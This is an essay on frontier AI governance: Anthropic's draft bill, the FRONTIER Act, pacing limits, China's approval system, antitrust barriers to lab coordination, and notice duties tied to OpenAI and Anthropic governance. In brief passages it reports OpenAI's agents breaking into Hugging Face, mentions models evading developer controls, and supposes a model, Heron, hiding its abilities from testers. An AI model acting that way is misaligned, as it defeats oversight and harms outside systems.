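Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in June 2026 about whether anyone outside a company should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's blueprint gave its outside evaluator no power to block deployment. Anthropic published its framework eight days later and asked for a statutory power to "block or deter" dangerous models.

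The Anthropic framework would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. One of the enforcement options it gives lawmakers would let an agency act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the reports showed or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer or ban it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

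The framework does not require a developer to give notice before releasing a model or to wait for approval. The developer would have to publish a system card when the model came out and a risk report every six months, and the evaluator would review the risk report. The aviation rules that Amodei cites are stricter, since a new type of aircraft cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified it.

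In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the bill represented the framework's proposals. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

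The numbers closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. Under the House bill, the Secretary orders the developer to stop and the developer may later go to court, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the Secretary to go to court first. According to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

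Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that officials never use the power. Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so the government has to take a model down first and argue about it later.

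A court can move quickly. Mowshowitz acknowledges that American officials can already get an immediate order against an imminent workplace danger without warning the employer. The more serious weakness of Anthropic's draft is probably that the department could lack information. It would have to make its own case, separate from the evaluator's, about a model it had perhaps just heard of. Officials reviewing mergers also have to persuade a judge, but they get a filing and at least a month to prepare. The published accounts of the draft mention no such waiting period.

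Safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic has said it will change the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino promised more precise wording on state laws and said the company would keep discussing the standard for blocking a model.

### Limits on the pace of development

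Neither bill would stop a developer from immediately using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei addressed this problem in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five measures: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself. The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Embedded evaluators could make much formal notice unnecessary, since they would learn of a training run or a new internal model at about the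 same time as the staff.

A fixed wait is weaker than approval because work can go ahead when it ends without anyone's consent. It would, however, give officials time to object if they had the power to. Heron finishes training on 26 May, so under Amodei's proposal it could not work on its successor until sometime between 25 July and 24 August.

Anthropic's own commitment covers a much shorter period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes its promise not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models for 14 days after training. For Heron, that period would end on 9 June, six days before staff began using the model anyway. Häggström calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks even the wider plan falls short, because making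 superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress and the United States does not lead China by that much. Lifland would pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

Amodei's essay also revealed a delay to Anthropic's own training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The public learned of the delay because Amodei chose to write about it.

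OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz. A limit that companies agreed among themselves would involve government approval only if a public body decided when they could exceed it.

### China's approval before public release

China has run an approval system since 2023, though its rules describe it as filing. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August that year, require a security assessment and a filing from anyone offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials have interpreted this broadly to cover most public chatbots.

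The developer first tests its own model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there examine the file and try out the model before the national office makes the final decision. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical standard from February 2024, requires at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

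Companies do wait for approval. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, after the regulator had approved it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Chinese developers have since produced the world's leading open models, so an industry can evidently move fast even when it needs approval before release.

But the Chinese system mostly tests the content a model produces. The first risks the standard lists concern "core socialist values", including content that might undermine the state. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer needs no approval for training, internal use or a release abroad. China has shown that a government can review hundreds of chatbots for forbidden content, but not that officials could judge a model's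 skill at designing pathogens as quickly, which is harder.

### The First Amendment

An American approval rule would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment makes courts very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning government action that stops speech before it happens. If a model's code or output counts as speech, a developer could argue that it doesn't need the government's permission to publish.

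The closest precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein objected to needing a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that software could be a form of speech. On appeal, according to Mark and Scher, the Ninth Circuit distinguished between code that people read and object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which an approval rule would most need to control.

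Supporters of an approval rule also think it would probably survive even if the First Amendment did apply, because courts allow some licensing schemes that have procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short fixed period, seek a prompt court decision and carry the burden of proof. Courts are usually less strict about licensing rules that ignore the content of speech.

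Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide before the government could block anything, which is the procedure preferred under *Freedman*. Critics of the draft tend to overlook this advantage. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days before a court could consider whether the Secretary had the facts right, though a developer could still argue that the law was unconstitutional. The government would have a much harder time classifying AI research than restricting models. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand proof that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

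They see administrative law as the greater obstacle to approval. Courts expect Congress to explicitly authorise powers this broad, so a president could not create an approval system by executive order alone. Even with a statute, an agency may take longer to write its rules than developers take to replace the models those rules cover.

### Capture, expertise and political misuse

The mechanism behind Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is plausible. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and a company with an approved model gains from every month its rivals wait for approval. Sacks would probably oppose a strict rule whoever proposed it, since Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes him as favouring little or no regulation.

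The usual reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act supports this, since it would require a licensed evaluator only for developers with billions in revenue. The leaked draft also suggests that Sacks may have been worried about the wrong kind of capture. Its critics thought it was too gentle on Anthropic. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Weak rules can serve the companies they regulate, as expensive ones can, so lawmakers should look closely at who licenses the evaluators and who pays them.

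Regulators' lack of expertise is a more serious objection. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to the House bill. The bill gives an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the job of licensing evaluators and writing the rules, yet it creates the post in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary must consult this official before issuing an emergency order but can ignore the advice.

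King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, answers that licensed evaluators would supply the technical judgement. Congress would not have to write detailed standards into law, and evaluators could update their methods as models changed. This is a good reason to prefer licensed evaluators to fixed tests, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad evaluator. The arrangement would also start slowly, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator.

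People on both sides worry about political misuse. An administration that can block models could favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one, and Anthropic has particular reason to fear this after its dispute with the Pentagon. Its framework would therefore let the agency act only on listed violations, require equal treatment of comparable models and give developers a fast appeal to the courts.

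Supporters of a statute answer that officials already restrict models without one. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. Mowshowitz argues that the Fable 5 dispute shows the government can already take a model down in practice, and that a formal power with quick court review would do less damage than improvised pressure.

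The FRONTIER Act tries to replace that pressure by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. A developer facing any other restriction on that ground could sue. But an administration that gave a different reason, such as export control or the security of military supplies, could still act outside the procedure.

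## Notice to investors, cloud partners and rival labs

Governments want to hear about a developer's plans, and so do investors, cloud providers and even rivals. A developer can promise these private parties notice by contract, without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

### Why private parties want a warning

The main reason to give investors advance notice is that they have money at stake. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023. When the two companies reached a new deal in October 2025, Microsoft's 27 per cent stake was worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). At that valuation, a decision that made OpenAI 1 per cent less valuable would have cost Microsoft about $1.35 billion.

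Cloud providers need notice to do their job. A provider hosting the training of Heron, the hypothetical model, must have 100,000 chips and the electricity to run them ready by 1 March, so it may well know about the run before any government does. But it only needs to know how many chips to supply and when, and it can infer little from that about what the model will be able to do. A provider that also sells the finished model to its own customers has reason to ask for more information, and may pass on what it learns, as Amazon did when it warned about Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

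Rival developers build their models in similar ways, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. If the company that finds the trick tells the others before publishing it, they have time to fix their own models.

Some people at the labs also hope that notice could slow the race between them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the mood after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the break-in had forced the company to pause its training, and that developers might have to pace their work. In the prisoner's dilemma of the title, each company gains by speeding up, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. With advance notice of its rivals' decisions, a company at least doesn't have to assume the worst about them.

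In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI can keep this promise only if it finds out how close the rival is. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, observes that the charter gives no measurable criteria for when the promise applies.

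### What Microsoft and OpenAI told each other

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard about it one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited by Fortune (2023). Microsoft's $13 billion investment gave it no control over the board, whose members had a main duty to humanity, not investors.

Three days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said, "Surprises are bad." Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* that Nadella wanted a bigger role in OpenAI's governance but did not make clear whether Microsoft would seek a seat on the board. Altman soon returned after a backlash from employees, and within weeks Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board.

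With a week's notice, Nadella could have reassured customers and planned how to keep their services running. He could also have lobbied the directors against the decision, and he was central to the negotiations once the news was out. A board that expects its largest investor to resist a decision has a reason to keep it quiet. The directors' reasons for removing Altman are a separate matter, though one of their complaints concerned a decision Microsoft had made about GPT-4.

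In 2022, months before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested a version of the model on users in India through its Bing search engine. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to review such deployments beforehand, but Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, which found that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

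Altman did not tell OpenAI's own directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. Windows Central, drawing on the same newspaper, reports that an independent director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

The test seems to have done little harm. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model did not pose a huge risk. Her concern was that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful.

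The joint safety board was stronger on paper than most of the notice duties that governments have considered, because it was supposed to approve deployments, not just be told about them. It failed because Microsoft could deploy the model without its approval. A developer that wants an approval requirement to work could keep technical control of the model until the reviewers sign off. It would also need to require executives to report any breach to its directors, who would otherwise have to rely on an employee to mention it.

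### Who decides that AGI has arrived

One term in the later agreements between the companies looks a little like notice. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain by declaring that it had. The software developer Simon Willison traces the clause's history, including reports that the companies at one point tied AGI to systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit.

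Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so Microsoft could expect some warning before it lost its exclusive rights. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration mattered much less. Willison's account suggests that the AGI clause ended in April 2026.

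This kind of verification protects a commercial partner from a false claim of AGI, but it does little for anyone worried that the claim is true. The panel's work began only when OpenAI made a declaration, so OpenAI could have built AGI without triggering a review if it said nothing. The published terms also did not require OpenAI to wait for the panel before using or releasing the model.

Other developers may have promised their investors or cloud providers more. Most of these contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how common notice clauses are. Even a good clause would be a limited safety measure, because the partner can agree to waive it and may press the developer to launch sooner if it learns of a delay.

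### What the labs share through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large developers fund to work on safety. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects that the agreement covers: flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

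By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures under their information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership, which would matter because Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, and the Chinese labs are not members.

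None of this amounts to a duty to give advance notice. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum treats information sharing among developers as continuous rather than triggered by particular events. A member that discovers a dangerous ability halfway through training can tell the others then, well before release, but it can also wait until launch day or keep the discovery to itself. The published terms do not mention planned training runs, release dates or changes of leadership.

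The nearest thing to advance notice concerns publications. The Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's misuse reports. If these researchers heard before the public did, they could start working on fixes before attackers could read how the jailbreaks worked.

The agreement also restricts recipients to using the information for safety or security purposes, such as testing models and detecting attacks. A product manager who learned from the exchange that a rival's new model was unusually good at biology would not be allowed to use that fact to plan a launch. It is unclear whether anyone could detect such a use. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't see how the members enforce it.

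### What experts thought in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey on what developers should do to 92 experts at AI developers, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. The survey's 50 statements included proposals that developers should notify governments, the people a model might harm, and other labs before deploying a powerful model.

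On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements, but telling other labs was among the least popular, far behind measures such as risk assessments before deployment, which 98 per cent supported. The researchers picked the experts themselves, and many already worked on AI safety, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider industry would accept. The responses also predate Altman's dismissal, the first of the American state laws, and any lawsuit against the labs for coordinating.

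### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually judge an agreement by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the reasons for them, including agreements between competitors to limit output.

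A company that only tells a rival about a dangerous model hasn't agreed to anything. The legal trouble starts when the rival is expected to respond. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme proposed by Schuett and Alaga. Under it, a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on that model and notifies the other developers, who then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

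Felstead sees little legal risk in each company deciding for itself whether to stop, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A contract to stop would make the pause credible, but a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output. The duty to notify would then help a plaintiff, as evidence of the agreement and its terms.

Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would have to advise it to rely on that, and losing could mean paying three times the damages.

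On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

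The allegations are unproven, and working together on safety differs from agreeing to slow down. But the case gives every developer a reason to be careful about what it tells a rival. If Heron's developer wrote to its competitors that it would delay the model's release until October, a plaintiff could call the letter an invitation to do the same.

Officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and relief from antitrust law (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests the administration came to share it. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing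 of the AI Frontier*).

Their suspicion is reasonable when the request covers a coordinated slowdown, which could raise prices and protect the leading companies from challengers. It is less reasonable when one lab is warning another about a jailbreak. Under the September accord with the White House, six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord doesn't remove the legal risk. A president can't exempt companies from a statute, and neither state attorneys general nor private plaintiffs have to follow federal enforcement policy.

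### Rivals and partners who compete

Sharing launch dates could intensify the race even more than sharing test results. If Heron's developer told its competitors on 2 August that the model would be out on 1 October, one with a nearly finished model might rush to launch in September. Knowing the date would give that competitor a large commercial advantage without helping it with safety.

A partner can also be a competitor. In early 2023, Microsoft was adding GPT-4 to Bing while OpenAI was promoting ChatGPT. Lokmat Times, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly because the model might give inaccurate and strange answers, and that some Microsoft employees worried ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder". The warning proved sound, but Microsoft could reasonably have wondered whether a company with its own chatbot was giving impartial advice.

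The same conflict made Microsoft's seat as a board observer awkward, since an observer can hear a competitor's plans. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 amid antitrust concerns, and Meyer (2024) welcomed the outcome in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*. OpenAI instead promised regular meetings with its partners and investors (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI can choose what to disclose at these meetings and when, so they protect against surprises less well than an observer seat.

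A contract could partly address this by naming who may read a notice. For instance, Microsoft's finance and data centre staff might need to know about a coming launch, but the people who set prices for its own AI products would not.

### Safer ways to warn a rival

The simplest remedy is to share only what the recipient needs for safety. A developer can describe a jailbreak and how to block it without saying which product it was testing or when that product will launch. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that companies need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

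A neutral intermediary could remove more of the commercial detail. Suppose tests in late May show that Heron can hide its abilities from testers. Its developer could tell a safety institute, which would send other developers a description of the problem and a test for it, without naming Heron. Each recipient would decide independently how to respond. Because there are so few frontier developers, the recipients might guess whose model it was, but they would not learn its size or release date.

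Using an intermediary doesn't solve the antitrust problem if the intermediary also gives the labs orders. Felstead considers a version of the pausing scheme in which each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when everyone must stop. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

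In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body could pass warnings between labs. However, brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. A body founded by three competitors would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision unless Congress provided them.

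Antitrust specialists mostly want guidance rather than an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts thought real safety work could be distinguished from collusion under existing law, though many wanted the agencies to explain how. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

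The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and state whether it would object, a procedure called a business review. The department and the FTC could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into the subject.

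Felstead suggests that Congress copy the exemption it created in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. An older law on joint research already limits plaintiffs to their actual losses in some cases, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would suit shared testing better than a pause. Congress could also require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, since a company that stops to comply with the law is not conspiring with anyone.

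## Notice of changes in leadership, ownership and safety rules

New owners or managers can drop a developer's earlier safety promises. Suppose Heron's developer tells a safety institute in May that outside experts will test the model's safeguards before its release on 1 October. If a new owner buys the company in August and cancels the tests, the institute is relying on a promise that no longer holds, even though Heron itself has not changed. With notice of the sale, the institute could ask the buyer about the tests before the buyer controlled the model's weights.

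A company can also weaken the internal bodies that oversee its releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, can halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and caused other delays by asking for more data.

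How much notice is reasonable depends on the change. Selling a company or rewriting its charter takes months and is hard to reverse, so giving a few weeks' notice is a small burden. Dismissing a chief executive can be urgent, and OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 was reversed in less than a week.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which controlled the company, decided to remove Sam Altman without telling him or the chairman, Greg Brockman, who were the other two directors. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever.

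Brockman published an account of the events on the evening of Friday 17 November. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had learned of Altman's removal the night before, because she was to become interim chief executive. Altman learned of it on a video call at noon on Friday. About 20 minutes later, Sutskever called Brockman and told him he had lost his seat on the board. OpenAI announced the decision at about the same time, giving Microsoft a minute's warning, and the rest of the management team found out shortly afterwards. The announcement gave little explanation beyond the charge that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

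Toner explained the secrecy in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. The directors believed that if Altman suspected anything, he would do all he could to undermine them before they could act, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

In the same interview, Toner said that the board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman disputed her recollection of events in general. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. That may explain why managers thought the release unimportant, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that nobody told the directors. A notice rule triggered by training compute or new capabilities would probably have missed ChatGPT, the release that brought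 AI to the general public, because the underlying model was not new.

Secrecy let the directors dismiss Altman, but within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back, after more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers and had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without giving key stakeholders advance notice or Altman a chance to respond. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

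It is hard to know whether a slower, more open process would have gone better for the directors. With a week's warning, Altman's supporters might have prevented his removal instead of reversing it.

### What OpenAI must tell two attorneys general

Because OpenAI's parent is a charity, state officials can intervene in its affairs on the public's behalf, and some campaigners wanted them to do so forcefully. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that the whole enterprise had clearly been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

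Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After a year of negotiation, Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

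Both officials obtained a right to advance notice. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the mission in the company's charter;
- a charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduces the rights of its special shares;
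- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The memorandum also requires the nonprofit to include all the material facts in its notice. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI can't start the 21-day period with a vague letter. A notice that arrives at 6 pm on a Friday normally counts from Monday. The attorney general may hire experts to review the decision at the nonprofit's expense.

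The Delaware announcement promises advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" but does not specify how many days. Not For Private Gain reports that Delaware's terms also require 21 days' notice of the same decisions, except a move out of California.

These duties require notice, not approval. The Effective Altruism Forum summary *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes their purpose as letting the attorneys general review a transaction before it is complete. The California memorandum doesn't require the nonprofit to wait for consent after the 21 days, but the attorney general reserves all other legal rights, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about the terms. An attorney general who objected could therefore use the three weeks to prepare a case.

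The notice requirements have gaps. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, but such a sale requires 21 days' notice to California only if it also involves one of the four listed changes. The nonprofit must notify California in advance of any material change to the safety committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period, so notice given the day before might be enough. If OpenAI amends the contract that gives the committee its approval right, it only has to provide the amendment "promptly".

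The terms would not have given anyone warning of the chief executive's dismissal in November 2023 or the replacement of directors that followed, because neither kind of change is on the list. The omission may be deliberate, since the attorneys general were protecting the charity's control of the company and had less reason to care who managed it day to day.

As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no decision that would have triggered the 21-day notice duty. The campaign also notes that OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Going public would not itself require notice, but a new share structure would if it materially reduced the nonprofit's rights.

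### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives a private body the kind of advance notice that OpenAI owes to state officials. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and gave it special shares with the power to elect a growing number of directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), these shares also entitle the trustees to advance notice of key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation.

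Outsiders have learned some of the details from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which is filed with the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis from 2024, found that the company had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. It suggested that a threshold of 2 per cent might be better than 50, though possibly costly. A low threshold would alert the trustees to a buyer slowly building up a stake, but it would also require notice of many ordinary investments.

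According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before Anthropic listed its shares also required the company to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. OpenAI's agreement with California has no such clause. A buyer that wants a lab's technology may care more about the weights than the shares, so Anthropic's clause covered a sale that a rule about ownership could miss.

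Five days is much shorter than 21, but the trustees have more power to act in that time. A state official who objects has to persuade a court, whereas the Trust can elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors, who can vote against a proposal. The Trust's directors hold a majority only if it fills all four of its seats on the seven-member board. In early October 2026, one of those seats had been vacant since May, so its directors had three of six votes and the chief executive could break a tie.

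Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The listing also changed how control of Anthropic could be transferred. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders would receive a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Somebody could then buy every share on the stock market without gaining a majority of those votes. But control might shift if the membership of the founders' company changed, even without any transfer of Anthropic shares. A notice rule would need to cover that case explicitly.

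### Charity law and the stock market

The 21 days' notice in OpenAI's agreements has a precedent in California law, which requires charities formed in the state to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before they dispose of all or substantially all their assets outside the ordinary course of their activities. The law requires this because a charity has no owners who could object, and a court may struggle to recover assets once the charity has sold them too cheaply. The OpenAI agreement applies the same reasoning to control, because the right to appoint directors is arguably the charity's most important asset.

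Investors in listed companies usually hear about a change of leadership after it happens. American securities rules give a listed company four business days to report that its chief executive or another senior officer has left, that a director has resigned, or that control has changed. If a board dismisses its chief executive on a Friday, the report is due by the following Thursday, or later if there is a public holiday in between. Most boards announce the change before the deadline.

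Some structural changes come with advance notice. If shareholders have to vote on a charter amendment, the company must send them a description of it before the meeting. When controlling shareholders approve a change by signing a consent form instead, the other shareholders generally get an information statement at least 20 days before the change takes effect.

These rules now apply to more frontier developers. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, and that SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, raised $75 billion in its own listing in June. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory were already listed.

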